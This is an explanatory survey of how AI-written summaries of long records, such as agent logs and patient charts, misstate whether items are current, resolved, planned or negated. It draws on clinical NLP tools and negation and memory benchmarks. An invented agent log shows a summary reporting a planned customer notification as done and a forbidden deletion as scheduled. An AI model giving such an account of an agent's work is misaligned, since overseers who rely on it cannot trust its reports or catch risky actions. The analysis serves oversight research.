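# Errors of temporal status and negation in AI summaries of long records

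## What a summary must preserve besides the facts

Errors of temporal status and negation occur when a summary includes a real item from its source but misstates its status, such as whether it is current or whether it happened at all. For example, a hospital summary might list a pneumonia that cleared up in March among the patient's current problems. A report on an AI agent's work might say that the agent informed a customer when it had only proposed writing to her. The pneumonia and the message both appear in the source, so a reader checking for invented material may miss the error.

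Language models now write many of the summaries in which these errors occur. The record is the full source that a summary condenses, such as an agent's log, a patient's chart, or a case file. The overseer is the person who must judge or act on what the record contains but might read only the summary.

### Why overseers read summaries

Reviewers rely on summaries mostly because the records are too long. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading their output, and its trajectory is the ordered record of everything it read, wrote and did. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes trajectories that run to hundreds of pages and warns that reviewers' time cannot grow at the same rate. One run analysed in the paper, in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper, came to almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments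 that language models process). Sub-agents, to which the main agent had delegated tasks, accounted for 89% of those tokens. The run also included eight compactions, in which a model-written summary replaces the agent's working history and the agent continues from there, so the agent under review was itself working from summaries.

Developers who give a coding agent a task often read little more than its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), who studied 5,851 coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that the agent writes this message itself, whereas older research on trust in automation assumed displays built by a designer. The AI developer Anthropic monitors misuse of its computer-use feature by having a model summarize each interaction, then summarize those summaries in an overview that helps reviewers decide what to look at. Showing people more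 of the log is not an easy fix. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that people checking an agent's work missed small but consequential errors when the display listed every step with summaries in between.

Medical charts have grown in much the same way. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes available to emergency physicians at one American health system. In 2006 the median patient arrived with 5 earlier notes, about 1,700 words. By 2022 the median was 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. These counts exclude laboratory and radiology reports. An emergency physician who sees three new patients an hour has twenty minutes for each and spends only a small part of that reading the chart.

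*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes a summary tool at UC San Diego Health that ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Patterson and colleagues' median chart for 2022 was 98,308 tokens long. Newer models can take in far more, but with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the note that reversed an earlier finding could easily be one that nobody had selected for the summary.

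Readers who don't know the case are less likely to catch an error in the summary. A doctor who treated the patient last week will spot a healed fracture on the list of open problems. But *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) observes that a summary of a long chart is often the first thing a clinician learns about a patient they don't know. Such a reader has no memory to check it against. Case files in courts and social services also accumulate entry by entry and pass to people who were not there.

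### The four parts of a status-bearing claim

A status-bearing claim is a statement whose use to the reader depends on how things stand. It has four parts:

- what it asserts, including about whom or what;
- its polarity, that is, whether it affirms the thing or denies it;
- its temporal status, meaning where the fact stands in time at the end of the record: planned, current, resolved, withdrawn or replaced;
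- its certainty, or how firmly the source commits to it.

The parts can vary independently. "The agent notified the owner" and "the agent plans to notify the owner" differ only in temporal status. Apache cTAKES, an open-source program that extracts information from clinical notes, stores several of the parts in separate fields, including polarity (+1 or −1), uncertainty and whether a statement is conditional.

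A status error gives a real item in the record the wrong temporal status. One common form is the planned-as-done error, in which the summary presents something proposed, offered or scheduled as already carried out. A negation error turns a negative statement into a positive one, or the reverse, or changes what the negation applies to. Both differ from fabrication, where nothing in the source corresponds to the claim, and from omission, where the summary leaves out something in the source.

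Much evaluation work checks for fabrication and omission but has no separate category for temporal status. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in security reports of the kind an agent might write, to test how well a language model with a checklist graded them. Each single-flaw report had a missed finding, a fabricated finding, a finding attached to the wrong resource or an overstated impact. None presented a repaired weakness as still open, so the experiment cannot show whether the graders would have caught that error.

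*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in summaries of conversations into ten types, nearly all of which fall under hallucination or incompleteness. One type that falls under neither is viewpoint distortion, which covers summaries that turn what a speaker claimed to have done, or promised to do, into an event that took place. In the paper's example, an assistant offers to see what recipes it can find, and the summary describes the assistant as starting to look one up. Annotators found this error in 20.8% of 192 summaries of chats between people and an AI assistant. The paper also notes that an earlier benchmark, TofuEval, had a class for errors of tense and modality.

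Ramnath and colleagues regard viewpoint distortion as subjective and acceptable when little is at stake. That view is harder to defend for summaries of agents' work, because the distortion can often be checked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich explain that a coding session leaves a stated plan, a closing report and a log of tool calls, and that the surrounding software, not the agent, records the log. If the log contains no outgoing message, the agent did not send one through its tools.

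### An invented log and a faulty summary

The following log is invented. An agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database table to a new one.

| Time | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Backup of the old table completes. |
| 10:20 | Agent copies the customer records into the new table. |
| 10:31 | Test run: 3 of 48 tests fail. |
| 10:44 | User tells the agent not to delete the old table. |
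| 10:52 | Agent corrects a date format. Test run: 48 of 48 tests pass. |
| 11:05 | Restore check: backup file unreadable. |
| 11:16 | Scan of one server's access log: no evidence that the migration exposed customer emails. |
| 11:20 | Agent adds to its plan: notify the data owner. Log ends. |

A faulty summary of the log might read: "The backup is fine. Three tests are failing. The agent will delete the old table. The agent has notified the data owner. The migration exposed no customer emails." Each sentence is about something in the log, but each is wrong in a different way.

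| Source | Summary | Error type | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The backup completes, but a later check cannot read it | The backup is fine | Status error: superseded statement given as current | Nobody makes a new backup |
| Three tests fail, then pass after a fix | Three tests are failing | Status error: resolved problem given as open | An engineer hunts for a fault that no longer exists |
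| The user forbids deletion of the old table | The agent will delete the old table | Negation error: polarity reversed | Someone approves the deletion, or another agent carries it out |
| The agent plans to notify the data owner | The agent has notified the data owner | Planned-as-done error | The owner never hears about the problem |
| One scan finds no evidence of exposure | The migration exposed no customer emails | Negation error: the negation moves from the evidence to the exposure | The company closes a question that the scan left open |

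A superseded statement, as in the first row, was true or in force when recorded, but a later entry has made it obsolete. The log never marks the 10:02 entry as obsolete, and nothing at 10:52 mentions the three earlier failures. Both cases involve implicit updates, in which a later entry overturns an earlier one with no note of the change, so the summarizer has to work out the connection.

The third row would be a status error if the user had ordered the deletion and then withdrawn the order, because the summary would then present a withdrawn instruction as still in force. In the log, however, nobody ordered a deletion.

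The errors also make each other worse. An overseer who believes that the backup works has little reason to object to deleting the old table, but deleting it would leave the company with no intact copy of the original data. Saving space is a poor reason for these errors, since an accurate summary is only seven words longer: "The backup is unreadable. All tests pass. The agent must not delete the old table. The agent has yet to notify the data owner. A scan found no evidence that the migration exposed customer emails."

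The backup example also shows how an omission can produce a status error. Suppose the summary had "The backup completed at 10:02" instead. The sentence is true, and the first entry supports it. It misleads because the 11:05 entry is missing, and most readers assume that a completed backup works. It seems better to classify this case by the belief it produces than to call it a plain omission because no sentence is false. If the summary left out backups altogether, the overseer might still ask about them, but the true sentence removes the reason to ask. A summary contains a status error if someone who reads only the summary would be wrong about where an item stands at the end of the record, even when each sentence is accurate for the moment it describes.

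### How clinical language processing labelled status

Researchers who indexed medical text by computer faced the problem of negation long before language models wrote summaries. Doctors write down what they have ruled out, so a search for "pneumonia" that ignores negation also retrieves the records of patients who do not have it. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) introduced NegEx, a program that determines whether a finding mentioned in a sentence is absent.

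The NegEx program searches each sentence for findings and diseases from a standard vocabulary, then for 35 phrases. It ignores phrases that only resemble negations, such as "not ruled out" and "gram-negative". If a real negation phrase appears before or after a finding, with at most five words between them, NegEx marks the finding absent. On 1,235 findings in 1,000 sentences, it marked absent 77.8% of those that physicians had judged absent, and 84.5% of its "absent" marks were correct.

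Some of the misses involved time. NegEx had "no further" on its list of false negations, so it marked bleeding as present in a patient with "no further bleeding", while the physicians had marked it absent. A choice between present and absent cannot record that the patient had bled and then stopped.

In a companion paper, *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports* (2001), the team ran NegEx with more phrases over 42,160 reports of ten types. NegEx marked between 39% and 83% of clinical observations absent, depending on the type of report. Physicians who read a sample agreed with 97% of the marks. Agreement was lowest for "not", at 63%, because it is hard to determine which words "not" negates. In "This is not the source of the infection", for example, the infection is real. Overall agreement was high partly because the physicians had to use a broad definition of "absent",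 which covered findings the doctor denied, findings from the patient's past, and findings that were only a future possibility.

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) describes a program that gives each condition separate labels for negation, time (recent, historical or hypothetical) and whether the patient or someone else has it. Every condition starts as affirmed, recent and the patient's own, and a label changes only when a trigger such as "denies", "history" or "if" applies to the condition. On 90 emergency department reports, the program found 97% of the negated conditions, and 97% of its negation labels were correct. For historical conditions, the figures were 67% and 74%. "History" can refer to years of lung disease or a few days of a blocked nose, and some past conditions have no trigger. If the program misses a trigger, the condition stays labeled as affirmed and recent, so an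 old problem can be recorded as current.

In 2010 the i2b2 programme (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) set research teams a shared task of labelling medical problems as present, absent, possible, conditional, hypothetical or not associated with the patient. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* gives the example of an infection with laboratory results still pending, which counted as possible. In *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues describe the entry from MITRE, an American research organisation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 for present and 0.94 for absent but 0.63 for possible and 0.42 for conditional. About seven in ten of its errors left a problem at the default label, present.

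Resolved problems had no separate label. The guidelines put "his dyspnea resolved" (shortness of breath) under "absent", but Clark and colleagues found a sentence in the test data where loose bowel movements that had resolved were labeled "present". According to *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, the 2012 i2b2 task recorded polarity separately from whether an event was factual, conditional, possible or proposed. "Proposed" comes close to a label for plans.

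The right set of labels depends on what the reader will do with them. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label-Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) put flat denials in the same class as "No CT evidence of acute infarct" followed by a suggestion of an MRI scan to exclude a very recent one. That is sensible for their purpose, which was to stop false alerts from radiology reports. But an overseer deciding whether to warn customers about their emails needs to know whether a problem has been ruled out or just hasn't been found so far.

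*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an oversight tool that uses a simpler scheme for agents' logs. It groups an agent's actions by task, then labels the task containing the last visible action "Current" and all the others "History". If the tool treated each job in the invented log as a separate task, it would label both the repaired tests and the unreadable backup "History", though only the tests are settled. But the tool keeps the original evidence beside each action, so a monitor who opened the backup task would still find the failed restore check.

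## How language models handle negation

To report "denies chest pain" correctly, a summarizer has to recognise that "denies" is a negating expression, which linguists call the cue, and identify the part of the sentence it negates, called the scope. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) gives models a separate task for each, since a model can find the cue and still misidentify the scope.

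### Cues and their scope

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) counts single words, phrases, prefixes such as "im-" and suffixes such as "-less" as negation cues. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) worked with 214 English cues: 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, 36 other single words and 11 phrases. The phrases include "no longer", which matters for temporal status because it means that something is not true now and implies that it used to be.

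| Phrase | Cue | What it negates | What still stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies chest pain or fever but reports a cough | denies | Chest pain and fever | The cough |
| Tibial shaft fractures without displacement | without | Displacement | The fractures |
| Nontumoral lesion | non- | That the lesion is a tumour | The lesion |
| No longer takes warfarin | no longer | Present use | Past use |

The fracture and lesion phrases come from Weng and colleagues' labelling scheme, and the other two are invented. In the 6,000 radiology reports that Weng and colleagues labelled, about 15% of words belonged to a negative statement or to a speculation that did not point to an abnormality.

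Training on one kind of negation cue does not reliably help with another. Tan and Blanco gave small models extra training in predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation. The score of BERT-large, an older model, on a reading test about negation rose from 46.8% to 50.1% after training on negative prefixes and suffixes, but only to 48.3% after training on single words such as "not". Training on phrases such as "no longer" did not improve its score on questions containing such phrases.

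### "No evidence of X" and "not X"

"No evidence of pneumonia" means that no evidence was found, not that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. As with the access-log scan in the invented log, how informative the phrase is depends on how thoroughly someone looked. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" also contains a negation, but it means that the patient may have pneumonia.

Weng and colleagues put "cannot be excluded" in the same class as positive findings, since a doctor may need to act on it. They put cases in which movement or poor contrast kept the radiologist from judging in the same class as flat denials. A summary built on these two classes could report an unreadable scan as normal.

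People also disagree about the distinction between "no" and "no evidence". Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, used a language model to turn systematic reviews and clinical guidelines into more than 20,000 questions, then had human reviewers check a sample. The reviewers accepted 85% of the question-and-answer pairs, and most of the variation between reviewers came from how one of them handled "no" and "no evidence".

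In a test of 8,530 questions from systematic reviews, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly answered 40% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 17% of those whose answer was "no evidence". GPT-5 correctly answered 65% and 37%, but when it responded "no evidence", it was right only 30% of the time.

When guidelines were written as continuous prose, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 31.6% of the questions whose answer was "no", compared with 56.3% overall. One guideline stated that dry needling "provides no added benefit" to patients with chronic neck pain who were already receiving physical therapy, but the model answered that it did help. Wang and Chen describe this as a bias towards "yes" that is worst with double negations and indirect statements that a treatment does not work.

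Wang and Chen's own figures suggest a different main problem. GPT-4o-mini was correct 94% of the time when it answered "yes", so about 330 of its "yes" answers were wrong. It missed about 990 of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Even if every wrong "yes" was given to one of those questions, at least six in ten of the misses must have been answered "no evidence". In a summary, the equivalent error would present a settled negative as an open question, and somebody might repeat a test unnecessarily. Some of these misses may also reflect missing knowledge rather than misreading, because accuracy rose in a separate condition where the model was given retrieved articles.

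### Repeating the excluded answer

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) describes two studies from 2023. Truong and colleagues found that GPT-3 and related models often ignored negation, and that larger models did no better or did worse unless they had been trained to follow instructions. García-Ferrero and colleagues built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues. Further training reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

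By 2025 the results were more mixed. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall mostly handled negation well, but without worked examples, GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three inference patterns involving negation.

The largest recent test, in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), paired ordinary questions with negated ones, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would answer the second question. The 105,048 pairs come from six existing question sets covering general knowledge, logical reasoning and images. Each negated version only adds "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". A language model screened the candidates and rejected 17% of them, mostly versions with "never", which it judged to add a claim about time.

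Yoon and colleagues looked only at questions that a model had first answered correctly, and checked whether it gave the same answer after the negation.

| Model | Repeats its original answer | If it changes, gives the right kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
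| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest commercial models in any of these negation tests, both did worse than the open model Gemma 3 27B. Models were more likely to repeat their original answer when they were more confident in it. They also tended to reuse the same replacement answers. For example, a model that tends to answer "Paris" whenever it has to avoid naming a particular capital would be most likely to fail on "What is not the capital of France?"

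The questions are odd, though, and Yoon and colleagues told the screening model not to reject a question merely for being unusual. A person who types "What is not the capital of India?" may well have made a mistake, and a model could be answering the question the person seems to have meant. The repetition rates alone do not show whether a model is doing this or failing to process "not".

### What happens inside the model

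Yoon and colleagues also traced the effect of negation through four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. A language model processes text in layers, where attention heads carry information from one word's position to another and neurons transform it. Researchers can overwrite the output of one component and see whether the answer changes.

In Gemma 3 12B, "not" first affected the model's processing of the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". Several layers later, its effect reached the end of the prompt, where the model forms its reply, and shifted the model's internal state there in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

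The shift had three effects on later layers. Some attention heads put less weight on words such as "Spain", which weakened the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads strengthened the general category, so the answer would still be a city. A small set of neurons then promoted particular cities, which tended to be the same whichever city the model had to avoid.

On this account, the model makes the original answer less likely and an answer it already favours more likely, without using its knowledge of the right answer to decide what to exclude. It repeats the original answer if the suppression is too weak or if the favoured answer is the same as the original. In one attention head, negation cut attention to the words containing the answer from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

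Strengthening the mechanism corrected some errors. Yoon and colleagues took 606 cases in which Gemma 3 12B had wrongly repeated its answer. Removing what the selected heads retrieved left 94.9% of the answers unchanged, doubling the neurons' response to negation left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6% unchanged.

The account is incomplete. If negation is less effective on confident answers because the heads retrieve them more strongly, retrieval should be stronger in the failures, but Yoon and colleagues did not find this in any of the four models. The shared shift also mattered less elsewhere, and removing it at the layer used for the main comparison had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

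Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, offer a rival explanation. They gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", along with versions without the negation. The models preferred the right word in 45% to 58% of the negated sentences and in more than 90% of the others. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction.

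Zhou and colleagues attribute errors on negated sentences to attention in the later layers, which promotes words that often occur near the negated one, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Disabling that attention raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. They also found that models handle negation mainly by representing what the negated phrase means, so that "not gas" promotes "solid", and to a lesser extent by suppressing the original idea.

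The two teams disagree about whether a separate shortcut overrides negation or the effect of negation is itself too weak. Either way, the models usually register the negation, and errors arise later, when a strong association competes with it.

### A training fix and its cost

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. It takes the change that "not" already makes to the model's scores for possible answers and enlarges it until another answer beats the original by a margin that is wider when the model was more confident. The model then learns to match the enlarged change, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

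After training on one set of factual questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer to 96.6% of new questions from that set when they were negated, up from 58.1% before training. On the other five sets, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7%, and its replacement answers became slightly less varied.

Other methods had worse side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample replacements changed answers about as often as the new method, but the model then relied on a handful of stock replies. Two methods that penalised the original answer often produced the wrong kind of reply. The new method worked less well when the original answer was also the replacement the model most favoured, and the trained model changed such answers only 40.2% of the time. The evaluation did not include summarising.

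### When the wording of the question matters

Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about inferences with words such as "probably" and "must". Some questions differed only in how they expressed negation. For example, "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" have the same literal meaning and the same right answer in the benchmark. Models averaged 52.3% with "incorrect" and 33.6% with "not correct". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 78.1% to 20.8%. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where possible.

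A score of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the model was giving the opposite answer quite consistently. Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% with the prefix to 84.5% with "not". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that English speakers often use "Is it not correct that…?" to invite agreement, and Sonnet's answers fit that reading. The gap is therefore better evidence of how the model responds to leading questions than of whether it understands denials. It still gives overseers a reason to avoid asking a model "Did the agent not notify the owner?"

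Hasan and colleagues cite *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) for the finding that open models approved of forbidden actions in 77% of cases when the wording contained a simple negation, and in 100% when the negation was compound. The experiment did not test whether models do things they are told not to do.

Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas, each followed by a proposal to agree or disagree with. In one, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The proposal was either that he should rob the store or that he should not. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "He should not rob the store" as endorsing the robbery.

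The 77% and 100% figures come from four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. These models mostly disagreed with whatever they read, agreeing with only 24% of the "should" proposals and about 23% of the "should not" proposals. The 100% figure comes from a longer wording that also changed the goal and added a condition, so Elkins and Chun do not attribute it to negation alone. Commercial models changed less under simple negation. The American ones went from 25% to 34%, and the Chinese ones from 37% to 21%.

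Human coders then read 198 of the responses. The scoring had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 of them were not, usually because the model's stated reasons opposed the action. Elkins and Chun treat the headline rates as upper bounds and say they did not test whether models obey instructions. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to the wording as the version that does not, a result relevant to newer systems.

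### Denials in a text the model can read

When a record says that something did not happen, a summarizer must keep the negation attached to the right event or fact. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to this task than asking a model to name a city that is not the capital of Spain. Models were given one or three short statements, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and asked whether a claim was true, false or impossible to determine.

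Doan and colleagues tested whether seven language models could judge a claim from statements in a prompt. Qwen3-8B was almost always right when the prompt contained one statement about the same event as the claim. With two irrelevant statements added, it was still right 98.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the smaller Phi-4 Mini. Negating an irrelevant statement hardly ever changed Qwen3-8B's answer. But only three of the seven models passed all the tests. The other four scored below 60% when the claim and the statement concerned different events and the right answer was therefore that the claim could not be judged. A summarizer with that weakness might apply a denial of one symptom to another.

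Results on real radiology reports are more reassuring. Weng and colleagues asked models to delete every negated or harmlessly speculative passage and leave the rest alone. They checked whether 12 alert words, including "fracture" and "infarct", remained where they should. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemma 4 scored 0.957 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.950. Small specialised models trained on 4,200 hand-labelled reports did slightly better, scoring up to 0.985.

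GPT-5.3 Chat caught 98.8% of the alert words negated in ordinary phrases and 97.2% of those negated in shorthand, such as a minus sign in brackets before "metastasis". Gemma 4 caught 97.4% of those in ordinary phrases but only 81.5% of those in shorthand. Both models were given worked examples, which may have helped a good deal. On a separate set of about 80 reports, without any examples, Gemma 4 scored 0.878 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.836. Many summarizing tools run without such examples.

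### Which failures should carry over to summaries

None of these experiments involved a model writing a summary, so they can show which sentences are worth checking but not how often summaries of real notes reverse a denial.

Double negation is a likely source of errors. "Infarct cannot be excluded" becomes its opposite if a summary shortens it to "infarct excluded", and Wang and Chen found GPT-4o-mini weakest on such sentences. The good radiology scores are weak evidence that models handle these sentences well, because they don't include a figure for how often models correctly kept "cannot be excluded", and the test reports contained only nine alert words in harmless speculation.

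Negation should also cause trouble when the negating word is far from what it negates, although the evidence is less direct. A doctor may write that a patient denies chest pain, palpitations, breathlessness on exertion and swollen ankles, where "denies" applies to all four. A summary that mentions only the swollen ankles has to keep the negation from the start of the sentence. Agents' logs can have the same structure. For example, a user may write "Do not do any of the following until I confirm" and list six actions, the last of which is deleting the old table. The statements that Doan and colleagues used were too short to test this.

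Compressed lists of negatives have both problems and also use shorthand. A line such as "fever –, cough +, rash –" gives a model very little context, and Gemma 4's results show that a model can read full sentences well and still misread symbols. The summarizer may also create such a list by packing several denials into one line, which leaves the reader to work out which items the "no" covers.

Other failures may not carry over to summarization. A faithful summary of "denies chest pain" does not need a replacement symptom, so a model's tendency to produce a favourite alternative should matter little. Hasan and colleagues' benchmark uses leading questions, which a plain instruction to summarize a chart does not contain. Disagreeing with a moral proposal is also a different task from reporting that a user forbade an action.

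Yoon and colleagues found that negation failed more often when the model was confident of the original answer. That part of their finding may still apply to records, which sometimes deny what a reader would expect. If most patients with a certain diagnosis take a certain drug, a model may be more likely to misreport a note that this patient does not take it. The same may be true when an agent's log says that a routine step, such as a backup, did not happen. Comparing expected and unexpected denials in otherwise identical records would test this idea.

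## How models decide which statement is current

A summarizer that reads every denial correctly can still get a record wrong, because a statement that was accurate at 10:02 may be false by 11:05. The summarizer has to read the entries in time order and work out the latest value that still holds for each item.

To decide which statement is current, a model has to work out the order of events, which may not appear chronologically in the record. It also has to notice explicit corrections, such as "ignore my earlier message, the meeting is on Thursday", and infer implicit updates, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the electricity in a new flat in Portland. Recent models handle simple cases of ordering and explicit correction well but are much less reliable at inferring implicit updates.

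### Putting events in order

The timestamp on an entry shows when someone wrote it, not when the events in it took place. A note from Friday might describe Friday's scan and then mention a fall on Monday. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists event order, durations, overlaps and causal chains as the subjects of temporal reasoning. One benchmark it covers, Test of Time, uses artificial facts and varies the order in which they appear, which helps separate reasoning about time from familiarity with the material.

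Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave five models 360 short narratives, most without dates, and asked for the temporal relation between every pair of events. The models had to choose among the 13 relations that James Allen defined in 1983, which cover every way of arranging two stretches of time, including one before the other, one during the other, and partial overlap.

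The models lost many points on format, because the scoring discarded any row of answers with the wrong number of symbols. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matched the annotators on 75.3% of the pairs it answered in a usable form, and GPT-6 Luna on 72.8%. Always answering "before" would have scored about 60% on the same pairs. Both models did far better on "before" and "after" than on partial overlaps, where no model scored above 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Overlaps matter in a medical chart, for example when a patient was still taking one drug as she started another.

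The models were also less accurate on flashbacks. When both the narrative and the accompanying list of events put the later event first, DeepSeek's accuracy on before-and-after pairs was 73.9%, compared with 91% to 92% otherwise. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy fell to 71.1%. Clinical notes often follow this order, starting with today's complaint and then going back through the patient's history.

A timeline without contradictions can still be wrong. DeepSeek contradicted itself on only 0.3% of the pairs it described in both directions, yet about a quarter of its answers disagreed with the annotators. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that most errors come from misreading the text, and few from failing to combine relations the models read correctly. They did not measure how well people agree on the labels, so nobody knows what a careful human reader would score. The experiment cost less than nine dollars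 in model calls, which suggests that the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

### Noticing an explicit correction

LongMemEval is a widely used set of questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Its standard version, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions, including 78 about facts that the user has updated, for which a good answer gives the new value. According to *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026), a memory system called Chronos, running on Claude Opus 4.6, answered 478 of the 500 correctly in March 2026. *Eywa* (2026) describes another system, which used the much older GPT-4o and scored 96.2% on the update questions and 87.2% on those about time.

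These scores suggest that models no longer have serious trouble with a single, clearly stated update. But *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) points out that LongMemEval spreads the updates to a fact over at most two sessions. A drug dose or a project plan can change many more times than that.

MemoryAgentBench has a harder test, which uses lists of numbered statements and a rule that the newest statement about a fact is the current one. In one list, statement 158 gives the capital of India as New Delhi and statement 341 gives it as Grosseto, so the model should answer "Grosseto". The test has four lists, each with between 455 and 18,332 statements, and 800 questions in total. Half of the questions depend on one fact and half on a chain of facts.

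In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a simple program that applied the rule without a language model. The program answered 80.25% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.0%. Gemini scored 90% on questions about one fact and 60% on questions about a chain of facts.

Some of Gemini's errors may not be errors. For 67 questions, the official answer can be reached only through a statement that the list later overwrites. One of these questions depends on the capital of India, which the answer key gives as New Delhi. Gemini was marked wrong on 60 of the 67, and these account for 30% of its wrong answers. But it also missed 98 questions that the simple program got right, 61 of them on the longest list.

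Finding the relevant statements may be harder for a model than choosing the newest one. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system that collects the candidate statements in one step and applies the rule for choosing among them in another. With GPT-4o, it scored 93% on single facts and 41% on chains in the longest list. Using ordinary code instead of a model to apply the rule added only 2 points on average, and nothing on the longest list.

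Real records also contain cases where the newest statement is wrong. Suppose a user tells an agent to pause a nightly export until Friday. On Saturday the latest entry about the export still describes it as paused, but the instruction has expired. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces StateMemBench, a benchmark built from cases in which a shortcut such as trusting the newest statement gives the wrong answer. In some scenarios a temporary exception lapses. In others, people mention a wrong value more often than the right one, or a number changes and nobody recalculates a second number that depends on it.

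The conversations state every change explicitly, and the shorter ones are only about 3,000 tokens long. Even so, the best model that read the full history, GPT-5.4 Nano, answered correctly 27.7% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly 14.9% of the time and gave the wrong answer predicted by the shortcut 64% of the time. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary records, because Fan and colleagues designed most of the scenarios as traps, tested small models and switched off step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed only 36 of 306 LongMemEval questions when the prompt contained all the evidence needed. Judges from two model families agreed that it had used outdated or incomplete information in 16 of those failures, though human annotators were less likely to say so.

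Sometimes two entries disagree. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which two reports put the same object in different places, with nothing to show which report was newer or more reliable. A system that kept only the last report gave one confident answer, which could be right only by chance. A summary of such a record should report the disagreement.

### When the obsolete statement is still in view

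A model may use an older statement even when the current one is in its prompt. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, took 74 questions from MemoryAgentBench for which the list contained one obsolete and one current statement. They wrote two prompts for each question. The first had the current statement and three unrelated ones. The second had the obsolete statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. In both prompts, they explained that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones.

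| Model | Current statement and three unrelated ones | With the obsolete statement swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Between them, the models went from a right answer to a wrong one 50 times. They gave the obsolete value every time.

Poikarayil and colleagues caution that the obsolete values often matched ordinary world knowledge and the updates contradicted it. One list first correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, then later names Thomas Kyd. The experiment therefore doesn't show that being out of date was enough to make a statement harmful.

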